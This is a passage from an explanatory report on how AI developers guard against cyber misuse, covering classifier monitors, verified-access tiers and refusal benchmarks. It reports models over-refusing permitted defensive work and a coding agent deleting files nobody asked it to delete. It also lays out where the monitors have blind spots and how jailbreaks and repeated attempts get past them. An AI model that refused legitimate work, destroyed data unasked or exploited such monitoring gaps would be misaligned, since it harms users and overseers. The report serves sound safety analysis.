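OpenAI also scans every conversation with GPT-6 Astra, using systems separate from the model. A fast topic classifier identifies messages about cybersecurity, whether or not they are harmful. It does the same for biology and chemistry, where the company has similar safeguards. A student's question about NotPetya and the technician's request for a wiper should both count as cybersecurity and go on to a slower reasoning monitor.

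The reasoning monitor is a model that OpenAI trained specially to work out which category of the company's threat taxonomy an answer belongs to, if any, and block high-risk answers. Running it only on relevant conversations presumably saves a lot of time and money, but the monitor never examines anything the topic classifier fails to pass on.

The reasoning monitor has the advantage of checking what the model wrote, since the same vague request can produce a harmless answer or a dangerous one. Its task is also narrower than the model's because it doesn't have to help the user. OpenAI uses it to enforce stricter limits than the model's training does, for example on AI agents searching for vulnerabilities at large scale, with exemptions for some verified users.

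In July 2026 OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 Sol and its smaller version, Terra, and it still uses them in GPT-6 Astra. They examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces an answer. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, then resumes or stops it. This means OpenAI can stop an answer before the user has the whole program. The topic classifier now relies partly on activations too. Because the patterns differ between models, OpenAI has to train and tune activation classifiers separately for each one.

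Anthropic also combines classifiers with training. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the company used probes, a related kind of classifier, to monitor three categories of cybersecurity use. Prompts to Claude Fable 5 pass through classifiers for cybersecurity and several other sensitive subjects, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

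A developer can change what the public gets from a model by adding safeguards, without building a different model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that prevent it from doing certain high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology.

### Recall and precision in an invented example

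Two measures describe how well a classifier works. Recall is the share of truly harmful cases that it catches, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful:

recall = harmful requests flagged / all harmful requests

precision = harmful requests flagged / all requests flagged

A classifier that flagged every request would have perfect recall, because it would miss nothing harmful, but very low precision, because most of its flags would be wrong. If it flagged only the most blatant request of the year, its precision would probably be perfect, but it would miss almost all the other harmful requests.

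Suppose that 100 out of 1,000,000 requests seek destructive code, and that a classifier catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. It would catch 90 harmful requests and miss 10. It would also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, because even a tiny error rate produces many errors across almost a million requests. Only about 8% of the flagged requests would be harmful.

Now suppose a slower classifier checks everything the fast one flagged, and keeps 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones.

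| | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the fast classifier | 90 | about 1,000 | 90% | about 8% |
| After the slower classifier | 81 | about 50 | 81% | about 62% |

The slower check removes about 950 false alarms but misses nine more harmful requests. Adding it can't raise recall, because the system blocks a request only if both checks flag it, so the ten harmful requests that the fast check missed still get through. OpenAI's topic classifier would flag far more harmless requests than the fast check in the example, because it sends everything about cybersecurity to the reasoning monitor. That does little harm if the monitor then lets the harmless requests through.

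A classifier's precision also depends on how rare harmful requests are. If 1,000 of the million requests sought destructive code instead of 100, the fast classifier's precision would rise from 8% to about 47% with no change to the classifier. A developer therefore can't assume the precision it measures in a test will hold in everyday use.

Classifiers make withholding easier to justify because they limit refusals to a small group of users. In the earlier invented example, a model's help is decisive for one saboteur in 50, and an attack does $1 million of damage on average. Refusing all million requests would then be worthwhile only if each refusal cost a legitimate user less than about $2, whereas blocking only the requests that fail both checks would be worthwhile even if each false alarm cost as much as $32,000.

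### How many hard cases the monitors catch

Real monitors handle cases that are harder to label. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the two-stage system for GPT-5.6 had a recall of 80.6% on cybersecurity overall, 74.9% on users' prompts and 79.8% on the model's answers. The test cases included borderline conversations from real use, cases supplied by OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples. Overall, the system missed about one in five of the cases it should have caught, though an open request for a wiper is probably easier to recognise than most of them. Recall on biology was much higher, at 94.8%, perhaps because attackers and defenders have less in common there. OpenAI didn't report precision with these figures, so they don't show how many harmless conversations the system would have stopped.

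The overall recall, 80.6%, is surprisingly close to the recall on answers. Presumably a case counts as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the answer. If the two checks missed cases independently, they would together have caught about 95%. The lower figure suggests that they mostly miss the same cases, and that checking both adds less protection than it seems to. OpenAI tries to avoid a similar problem in biology by training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that they are less likely to fail together.

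Results from February 2026 provide an earlier baseline that includes precision. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI reported these figures for the reasoning monitor alone:

| Content checked | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three in four answers the monitor flagged were false alarms. OpenAI accepted this so the monitor would catch as many dangerous interactions as possible, even if it sometimes blocked low-risk ones.

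These figures come from deliberately hard cases, which cybersecurity experts labelled by hand. Some were successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and others were borderline between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Recall on more obvious requests is probably higher. Precision in everyday use could be higher, because most harmless requests are easier to recognise than those in the test, or lower, because harmful requests are much rarer.

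The monitors' recall on answers fell from 88.8% in February to 79.8% in July. The test cases were different, and the July figures include requests that the topic classifier missed, so the fall is not good evidence that the monitors got worse. In February, OpenAI set that classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content, so some could still go unexamined. Testers have found gaps in these safeguards, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested GPT-5.6, expected further testing to find more.

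### When one layer covers for another

Tests in biology show how one safeguard can stop requests that another lets through. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version without the biological classifiers rarely refused requests to help someone evade screening. The versions with full production safeguards refused them throughout the testing. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test even without the classifiers.

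The classifiers worked as a backup should, but they would also have hidden the model's failure from anyone who tested only the finished product. If the classifiers had failed too, little might have been left to stop a harmful answer. Developers therefore need to test each layer separately as well as the whole system. The result comes from one biology test and doesn't show that cybersecurity classifiers would compensate for a faulty model equally well.

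### What happens after a block

Developers sometimes let a blocked user continue on another model instead of refusing outright. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the discussion site LessWrong, says that Fable 5 visibly moves a user to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when its classifiers are triggered. OpenAI lets people in ChatGPT and Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

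This compromise is much less useful against destructive code than against the search for unknown vulnerabilities, because a weaker model can also write a simple wiper. Moving the technician to an older model would help only if that model also refused the request or had its own classifiers.

OpenAI needed a compromise because its monitors had become much stricter. It reported that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. Much of the increase probably came from blocking a wider range of activity, since the earlier reasoning monitor already caught most of the hard cases in its February test. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the new safeguards prevented ten times as much harm.

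These safeguards also hindered some defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many were experiencing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* also acknowledges that safeguards against misuse can block legitimate defensive work, which is one reason the company offers verified access.

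### Reviewing the account

Account review uses information that no single conversation contains. The technician might ask for a wiper on Monday, for help with a suspicious script on Tuesday and for a list of backup servers on Wednesday. A monitor that checked each conversation separately might flag only Monday's request, but a reviewer who saw all three would have good reason to worry.

When an account crosses one of OpenAI's risk thresholds, the company may examine it further with automated systems and sometimes human reviewers. In February it described a system of strikes that could lead to expert review. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, block requests more strictly, invite the user to apply for verified access, or suspend or ban the account. It may act against dual-use work that the rules would otherwise allow if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern moving towards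 harm.

Many people use a model through another company's product, so the AI developer may see only that company's account. OpenAI lets these companies send an identifier for each user. OpenAI can then act against one user who tries to get destructive code without cutting off the product's other users.

A pattern of requests can also be misleading. In the hypothetical example, someone who sent 1,000 harmless requests would have about a 5% chance of having at least one fail both checks. The chance would be higher for a professional whose ordinary work resembles an attack. A single flag is therefore a poor reason to ban anyone, and OpenAI calls account enforcement a coarse tool that may catch valuable defensive work. Reviewers also rely heavily on the monitors to flag accounts, so a request the monitors miss may never count towards a pattern.

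Account review comes too late to stop a first request that gets past the other safeguards. OpenAI worries less about a jailbreak that works for only one task, because serious hacking with a model takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges and an attacker would have to get past the safeguards repeatedly. If each harmful step independently had a one-in-five chance of getting through, all ten steps of a long operation would get through about once in ten million attempts.

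That reasoning is much weaker for a wiper. A simple one may take only a single answer, which would have the full one-in-five chance of getting through. Banning the technician the next morning wouldn't remove the program from their computer. Layers of safeguards therefore protect better against a long intrusion than against a short piece of destructive code. For the short code, most of the protection has to come from the model and its monitors before the answer is complete.

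### Deletions that nobody requested

These layers are little use when a coding agent destroys data during an innocent task, so OpenAI runs a separate misalignment monitor on GPT-6 Astra. The monitor compares the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, with what the user asked for. Among other things, it looks for destructive changes the user did not request.

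If the monitor detects a potentially serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In some products, the user can then review what happened and decide whether it is safe to continue. But the monitor runs alongside the agent instead of approving each action in advance, so it has very little time to stop an agent that can delete 48,000 files in under two minutes. OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

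## Verified access for security professionals and its limits

A monitor that blocks an attacker's request will also block a security tester who types the same words. Only the tester is authorised, and a model can't confirm that from a conversation. A tester could paste in a signed contract, but an attacker could forge one in a few minutes, and the model usually can't check with the client.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could come from someone planning to repair the software or someone planning to attack it. The word "my" doesn't prove that the user owns the code, because someone with a stolen copy would use it too.

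Anthropic and OpenAI offer verified access, which loosens the safeguards for users whose identity and work the developer has checked outside the chat. Individuals who apply to Anthropic show a government photo ID, describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give a legal name, address and business registration number. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check for itself, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

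These checks can confirm a person's identity and occupation, but not that the owner of a particular server agreed to a particular test. Anthropic asks in-house red teams, which attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. But that confirmation comes from the applicant. Even the technician in the earlier example might have passed every check until the day they were fired.

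### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged two older programmes into an expanded Cyber Verification Program. According to *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, one had given access to Claude Mythos, the company's most capable models for hacking, to organisations that secure critical software. The other had loosened the safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. The new programme has three tiers, which all include Mythos but differ in what the safeguards let people do with it.

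| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Intended users | Security staff, open-source maintainers, independent researchers | Penetration testing firms and in-house red teams | Teams with authority to test critical systems such as power grids |
| Work it opens | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised attacks, imitation of known attackers, offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
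| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic requires more evidence for higher tiers. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs at least a year of registration, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Applicants for Specialized Access, even those that run a power grid, must show that they have authority to test such systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each applicant for this tier with the US government.

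Anthropic bans "mass destruction of data or devices" in every tier. Even a team that the company and the US government trust to attack a power grid has no more permission to destroy data on a large scale than an anonymous free user. A botched test of a power grid could do more harm than a wiper on a few laboratory machines, but the grid's owner has a strong reason to learn where it is weak, and testers can rarely find that out without attacking it. They seldom need to destroy data as well.

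### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and split access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in August. Blue is for defensive work such as incident response and malware analysis, and individuals can apply. Red is for authorised attacks and advanced vulnerability research, and only organisations can apply.

The division depends on the model as well as the work. According to OpenAI, by late November Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but normally left the standard safeguards in place on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. An independent researcher who passes Anthropic's checks gets looser safeguards for defensive work on its most capable models, while OpenAI loosens them for the same person only on weaker or older models. Red doesn't give complete access either, because the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber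 needs separate approval. Approved users in OpenAI's Codex app also have to switch Daybreak on, which gives some protection against using a more permissive model by accident.

OpenAI's rules on destructive testing are less clear than Anthropic's. Its February announcement lists "destructive or unauthorized testing" among the things the programme is meant to prevent, which suggests that destructive tests are forbidden even with the owner's permission. But OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy exempts authorised testing that causes no real-world harm. A team that wants to erase its own laboratory machines could read the rules either way.

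The government version is stricter. OpenAI limits it to lawful, authorised defensive work and forbids offensive operations, deploying or improving malware, and sabotage. The ban on sabotage matters because a government may have legal authority to sabotage an enemy's network, which might have qualified if OpenAI had required only that the work be lawful and authorised.

Anthropic leaves more room for negotiation, as its usage policy allows it to sign contracts with certain governmental customers that tailor the restrictions to "that customer's public mission and legal authorities". The clause isn't evidence that any contract permits destructive code. In its verification programme, Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they are more likely to pass on or repurpose what they get.

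Looser safeguards also carry a risk when users are honest, because a coding agent with fewer restrictions may destroy something by itself. OpenAI urges Daybreak customers who give agents full access to switch to auto-review, a mode that checks actions needing elevated permissions before they run and can block those with a significant risk of being destructive.

### Rehearsing recovery from a wiper attack

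Suppose a hospital's security team has the board's written permission to rehearse recovery from a wiper attack. The team asks a model for a new wiper to release on an isolated copy of the hospital's network. The exercise should make the hospital safer, and it will harm nobody else if the isolation holds. If the copy is large, Anthropic's ban on mass destruction would still appear to cover the request, whichever tier the hospital belongs to.

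Most of the rehearsal can be done without a wiper. Managers can practise their decisions in a tabletop exercise, where they talk through an imagined attack and decide, for example, who may shut down the network, how wards will get medication records and when to tell patients. A model can write the scenario and add new problems as the exercise goes on, and this probably doesn't require verified access.

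The technical staff can practise by restoring backups onto blank machines. Restoring a blank disk is much the same task whether a wiper or a technician erased it, and an ordinary erasure tool can clear any test machines that aren't already blank. If the hospital has 2,000 computers and the team can restore 40 a day, restoring them all would take 50 days, which the board would want to know before an attack. A real recovery could be slower than a small drill suggests, because thousands of computers restoring at once would compete for the same backup servers.

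A harmless simulation can recreate some of the confusion of a real attack. The organisers might disconnect a few servers without warning, put fake messages on screens and send false alerts to the people on duty. This would test whether staff notice the attack and call the right people, without destroying any files.

A simulation can only roughly imitate the aftermath of a real wiper, which may leave some machines dead, others half working and others apparently untouched, so that the team has to decide which ones to trust. More importantly, a simulation may not show whether the hospital's security software would recognise a new wiper and stop it partway, because the software may react only to real destruction.

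Verified access covers the work before and after data is destroyed. A team with Red Team Access can imitate an intruder up to the point of destroying data, which should show whether the intruder could have reached the backups. A team with Defense Access can get help with incident response after a destructive attack. The ban on destructive code does little to hinder a hospital that mainly wants to know whether it could recover.

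Withholding wiper code especially hinders people who test security software, because their tests focus on the moment of destruction and old samples are a poor substitute for new code. An experienced team could write its own test wiper, though more slowly. An exception for such teams would be risky even if they were all honest, because a finished wiper could leak.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is most dangerous when people have direct access to a model, and much less so when they receive only a specific output, such as a fix for a vulnerability. A developer could apply the same principle to wipers by running one against a security product in a sealed laboratory and giving the customer only a report on what the product caught. Testers would get most of what they need without holding the code. However, the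 laboratory would be expensive to run for so few customers and might not closely match their networks.

### What the safeguards cost defenders

Both companies admit that they block work they mean to allow. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work", and that the company is trying to reduce false alarms on secure coding. The company warns that approved members may still meet refusals and blocks on permitted work. In July, Anthropic also said that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake.

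OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before GPT-6 Astra's release, predicted "more friction than we ultimately intend". It warned that the checks might interrupt defensive security work, and even tasks with no obvious connection to security.

*Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026), published by KIberblick, a German site for IT professionals, describes a developer who asked Claude Code to look for simple security flaws in his own project. Claude Code found one that he could fix with a single line, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He finished with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. Anthropic's help pages say that anyone may use its general models to look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, so the block seems to have been a mistake.

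Sebastian van de Meer, a German security blogger, had a similar interruption in September. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026), he writes that Opus 5.5 stopped partway through an answer and an older model took over, although he wasn't planning anything offensive. The same thing had happened several times while he was tracing a software crash. One possible reason is that the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Van de Meer applied for verification the same day, using his ID, blog and public profiles as evidence. He still thinks the restriction is right, and writes that he would have worried more if it hadn't existed.

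For some people the delay is short. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that its writer was blocked in the morning and approved by the afternoon. But Anthropic's two-day target is too slow for a team that has just discovered an intruder, so hospitals and other likely targets would do well to apply before they need help.

OpenAI has published some relevant measurements. OpenAI tested how often its models completed advanced security requests, such as combining several flaws into one working attack:

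| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference because it removes the separate blocking systems but not the refusals OpenAI trained into the model. Much of the test consists of work meant for Red, so these refusals aren't necessarily excessive. The result for GPT-5.5-Cyber is more troubling because OpenAI supplied that model to vetted researchers, yet it failed to complete more than 40% of the requests. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers had complained of persistent refusals, and its next specialised model largely fixed the problem on this test. The requests came from OpenAI's own collection, so the figures don't show how often approved users are blocked in their daily work.

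Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. He also said that fewer unnecessary refusals help researchers keep their momentum. OpenAI chose to publish his comment. The new model was also more capable than the earlier ones, so fewer refusals explain only part of the improvement.

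Locking out defenders could leave many vulnerabilities undiscovered. According to Claims Journal, Anthropic's partners used its earlier programme to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, a figure that comes from the company's own survey of partners. This is a good reason to give defenders more help finding flaws, but not to give anyone a wiper, because wipers don't find flaws.

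### Small teams, privacy and stolen accounts

Verified access gives AI companies influence over who succeeds in the security business. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that competitive advantage used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on access to models. A consultant who works alone can't normally get Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, however skilled they are. Anthropic also requires separate approval for work on clients' systems, which is most of what a consultant does. Applicants abroad may also find it harder to get access, because Anthropic considers whether local authorities could compel an organisation to hand over its access.

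The companies' main reply is that small organisations can benefit without being members. Anthropic lets business customers scan their own code with Mythos through a security product, and has set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source software. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a partner programme that lets approved security firms use the company's models in products and services for their customers. This suits a small hospital that wants protection and doesn't particularly want to run the model itself, but it doesn't help a lone consultant, who may have to compete with those partners.

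Privacy is a concern because Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data. KIberblick warns that a security analysis may describe unfixed weaknesses in a company's own product, and advises teams to consult their data protection and security staff before joining. *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, describes the arrangement as access in exchange for closer surveillance.

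Anthropic replies that it needs the data to monitor for misuse and detect bad actors. Some organisations already have an exemption, and the company plans to let eligible ones keep the data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI treats data retention separately from Daybreak approval, and its instructions for GPT-6 Cyber allow projects in which OpenAI retains no data. The objection is reasonable for a company with valuable secrets, but a developer that loosens its safeguards and also stops monitoring for misuse gives up two protections.

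Criminals also have more reason to steal an account with looser safeguards. OpenAI requires individual members to use a physical security key and account settings that disable passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. Members who lose all their keys and recovery codes may never get back into their accounts. Organisations must report suspected unauthorised use immediately. Anthropic requires an extra sign-in check and makes Defense members replace their API keys, the codes that let software use its models, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will stop accepting long-lived API keys and require sign-in methods that resist phishing. Organisations with Red Team Access must also carry out background checks.

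These measures should stop many ordinary thefts, but a thief who obtains a seven-day key may need only one answer to get a simple wiper. A hardware key also will not stop an approved employee who decides to attack their employer. The ban on mass destruction helps in both cases because it applies even to approved accounts.

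## How often models decline, and what the tests measure

A refusal rate is the share of requests in a test that a model declines:

refusal rate = requests declined / requests made

Published rates for malicious code and hacking help range from under 3% to over 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences between the tests. To interpret a rate, a reader needs to know what mix of requests the model received, who judged its answers, whether anyone checked that the code worked, and whether the product's other safeguards were on. None of the tests below gives a separate rate for destructive code.

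### RMCBench

Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) describe their *RMCBench* as the first benchmark for malicious-code refusals. They gave 473 requests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and nine small open-weight models. On average, the models refused 28.71% of the requests. They refused 40.36% of requests for new code, but only 11.52% of requests to complete supplied malicious code or translate it into another programming language. Llama-2-13B refused most often, at 48.84%, and Tulu-2-13B least often, at 2.96%.

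All eleven models are long out of date, so these rates don't describe current ones. They also understate how often the models refused blunt requests, because 100 of the 473 requests were jailbreaks. On the 80 most openly malicious requests, the models refused 60.80% on average, and GPT-4 refused 75%.

The 11.52% refusal rate is less alarming than it looks, because the answers varied widely in how much they added to what the user already had. In the translation tasks, the user already had the whole program. In most of the completion tasks, the missing part averaged 3.8 lines, and Chen and colleagues counted any completion as harmful, even if the new lines were harmless on their own. Even when those lines matter, they help less than a complete program would.

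Chen and colleagues concluded from the benchmark that models refuse less often as the supplied code gets longer, but this finding seems to rest on the wrong denominator. Their percentages for code completion, from 65.68% for the shortest requests to 0% for the longest, add up to 100%. They almost certainly show what share of all refusals fell into each length band, not how often the models refused at each length. If most of the requests were short, most of the refusals would involve short requests even if length made no difference.

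### The same rate from two different models

An overall refusal rate is a weighted average. If w₁ and w₂ are the shares of two kinds of request in a test, and r₁ and r₂ are a model's refusal rates on them, then

overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

RMCBench had 282 requests for new code and 191 that supplied code, which gives

(282/473) × 40.36% + (191/473) × 11.52% = 28.71%

If Chen and colleagues had used 191 requests for new code and 282 that supplied it, the same models would have scored about 23%.

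The average can also hide a difference that matters greatly for destructive code. Suppose a tester gives each of two models 50 requests for a working wiper and 50 requests to explain how wipers work.

| | Refuses code | Refuses explanations | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50% |
| Model B | 5 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 50% |

Model A declines most requests for wiper code and answers most students' requests for explanations, while Model B does the opposite. If the tester had used 80 requests for code and 20 for explanations, these same models would have had refusal rates of 74% for Model A and 26% for Model B.

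Real models may be closer to Model B. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, the May 2026 review by Young and Moody, cites their own unpublished test of thirteen coding models. The models refused nearly all requests for harmful information but far fewer requests for malicious code, with gaps of 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. If this result is right, these models are strictest about the requests whose answers are usually least dangerous. But nobody outside the team can yet check how they chose the requests or judged the answers.

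In RMCBench's published results, Llama-2-7B and MPT-7B had almost the same overall refusal rate, 38.27% and 39.96%. But on requests that supplied code, Llama-2-7B refused 12.57% and MPT-7B refused 33.51%.

A test that contains only malicious requests also can't detect over-refusal. A model that refused everything would score 100% on RMCBench but would be useless to a hospital that wanted to erase old disks. According to the review, Meta's CyberSecEval 2, from 2024, added a separate measure of how often models decline harmless security requests that resemble malicious ones. Any report of a refusal rate on harmful requests should also include a measure like this.

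### Who judges the answers

Reading thousands of answers takes people a long time, so researchers usually have another model label them. GPT-4 labelled all 5,203 answers in RMCBench, including its own. Chen and colleagues then checked 269 of them by hand and reported a weighted accuracy of 96.2%, but their published counts show that they agreed with GPT-4 on only 237 of the 269, or 88%.

In 27 of the 32 disagreements, GPT-4 called an answer harmful and the researchers called it unclear, often because the answer contained only a meaningless fragment of code. These disagreements don't affect the refusal rate. But GPT-4 counted 65 refusals and the researchers counted 60, so the benchmark may slightly overstate how often the models refused.

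Another model might have judged differently. Three experts labelled 300 answers for MalwareBench, a 2025 collection that the review covers. GPT-4o's labels matched the experts' about 80% of the time, and those of its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, matched about 67% of the time.

Results also depend on what the judge is told to count as harmful. If a model answers a request for a wiper with detailed instructions in plain English but no code, RMCBench counts the answer as harmful, because its rules cover guidance as well as code. HarmBench, a general benchmark of harmful requests, would not. Its rules, reproduced in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), require an answer to a coding request to contain code, "not just comments or instructions". A model could therefore look safer on HarmBench by describing a program instead of writing it.

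RMCBench would count an answer as a refusal if the model offered a recovery drill instead of a wiper. The judge in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) would too, because it counts redirection to a safe alternative as refusal. It counts partial help that includes harmful details as compliance. Counting redirection as refusal is sensible, but it means a high refusal rate may include many useful answers.

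Other responses are neither refusals nor answers. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns earlier than previous models, for instance by asking what a requested item is for before starting work. Such a question is often the best response to an ambiguous request for deletion software, but a test that stops after one reply can't show what the model would do next.

### Whether the code would work

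Chen and colleagues did not run the code in RMCBench or check that it could run. They counted an answer as harmful if it attempted the task, so a model that wrote broken malware scored the same as one that wrote working malware.

RedCode, the benchmark that runs agents' output in a sealed environment, found that more capable models such as GPT-4 produced more sophisticated and effective harmful software, according to the review. A capable model therefore needs a higher refusal rate than a weak one to be equally safe. A low refusal rate in 2024 may also have been less dangerous than the same rate would be today, because many of the programs models wrote then probably didn't work.

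A refusal rate measures only the model's part in an attack, even when the code works, so researchers cannot convert a benchmark result directly into a number of attacks prevented.

### What the review of thirteen collections found

Young and Moody's review covers thirteen collections of malicious-code requests released between July 2023 and October 2025, each containing between 100 and 12,662 requests. They tested no models for the review, and they did not calculate an average refusal rate because the collections differ too much for an average to be meaningful.

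In MalwareBench, 29 models refused an average of 60.93% of the original requests, but only 39.92% of the adversarial versions. CIRCLE, a 2025 benchmark, asked models to run programs that would exhaust a computer's processor, memory or disk space. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1% of those requests and GPT-4.1 refused 0.5%. Readers can't tell from these numbers alone whether the CIRCLE models were less careful in general or faced requests that looked more like ordinary programming.

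None of the thirteen collections included a statistic for how well independent judges agreed on which answers were refusals. If judges would often disagree, a difference of a few points between two models' refusal rates may mean nothing.

A small number of human labels exist for checking an AI judge, although the review says that no collection offers any. Its own entry on MalwareBench describes 300 answers that experts labelled, and Chen and colleagues also checked a sample by hand.

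Young and Moody also have an interest in the conclusion, which they disclose. They recommend that future collections use panels of AI judges and report how much the judges agree, and they give their own collection as the example to follow. The advice is reasonable, but the models on a panel can agree with one another and still all differ from people, so better agreement wouldn't replace a human check.

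### "Code as a Weapon" tested no models

Young and Moody's other May 2026 paper, *Code as a Weapon*, doesn't report how often models comply, although its subtitle describes a prompt bank "for measuring coding-model compliance". Its AI judges only sorted the 6,675 prompts into requests for code and requests for information. Young and Moody leave testing models' responses to later work.

The judges classed 4,748 of the prompts as requests for code and 1,923 as requests for information. At least four judges agreed on 95% of the prompts. Future refusal rates should be easier to interpret with this split, since a tester could report a rate for each kind of request and so distinguish Model A from Model B.

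A single refusal rate on the 4,748 code requests would still be hard to interpret. Two of the eight collections supply 62% of the requests, so they would largely determine the result. One of them, Scam2Prompt, contributes 971 ordinary-looking programming requests that never state a harmful purpose. The danger is that the model's code may contain links to scam websites. A model that refused these requests would probably also refuse many legitimate programmers, and answering them is fine if the code contains no such links.

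*Code as a Weapon* also shows why kappa, the measure of agreement that corrects for chance, can be low even when judges are reliable. On the RMCBench requests, the judges' average agreement was 97.5%, yet kappa was slightly below zero. Almost all of these requests ask for code, so judges who nearly always answer "code" will agree on nearly all of them by chance. That leaves almost no room for agreement beyond chance, and a few stray votes are enough to push kappa to zero.

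### Developers' own results

Developers test much newer models, but their results depend just as heavily on which requests they choose. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did far better on cybersecurity requests from real use than on jailbreaks.

GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of those jailbreaks, compared with Sol's 59.0%, but part of the improvement may come from how OpenAI built the test. Attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to score badly. Astra may have done better partly because the prompts weren't written to defeat it. However, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra can't have scored well merely by learning to recognise one attacker's style.

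OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations from real use have a similar bias, because the company built them around cases that its existing models handled poorly. It warns that the error rates don't represent normal traffic and that readers generally shouldn't compare scores across system cards, since the tests and graders change. The main measure is the share of responses that break none of OpenAI's safety rules, rather than the share that are refusals, so a bare refusal and a helpful safe completion both pass.

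OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add needless warnings, and that it also handles harmful requests more safely. This is better evidence of good judgement than a higher refusal rate alone, because a model can't improve on both measures just by refusing more. However, the result covers OpenAI's safety categories in general, and legitimate requests are harder to distinguish from misuse in security than in most subjects.

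In tests of coding agents, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, and still helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests more reliably, but also refused more requests it should have helped with. Both companies assessed their own models by their own rules, so their results can't show which company's models are safer.

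A per-request refusal rate also makes a model look safer than it is against a persistent user. If a model refused each attempt 91.5% of the time and the attempts were independent, it would refuse all five of a user's attempts only about 64% of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, because a model that has refused a request once is likely to refuse a similar one. OpenAI accounts for persistence in a separate test, in which the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt.

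### The model or the product

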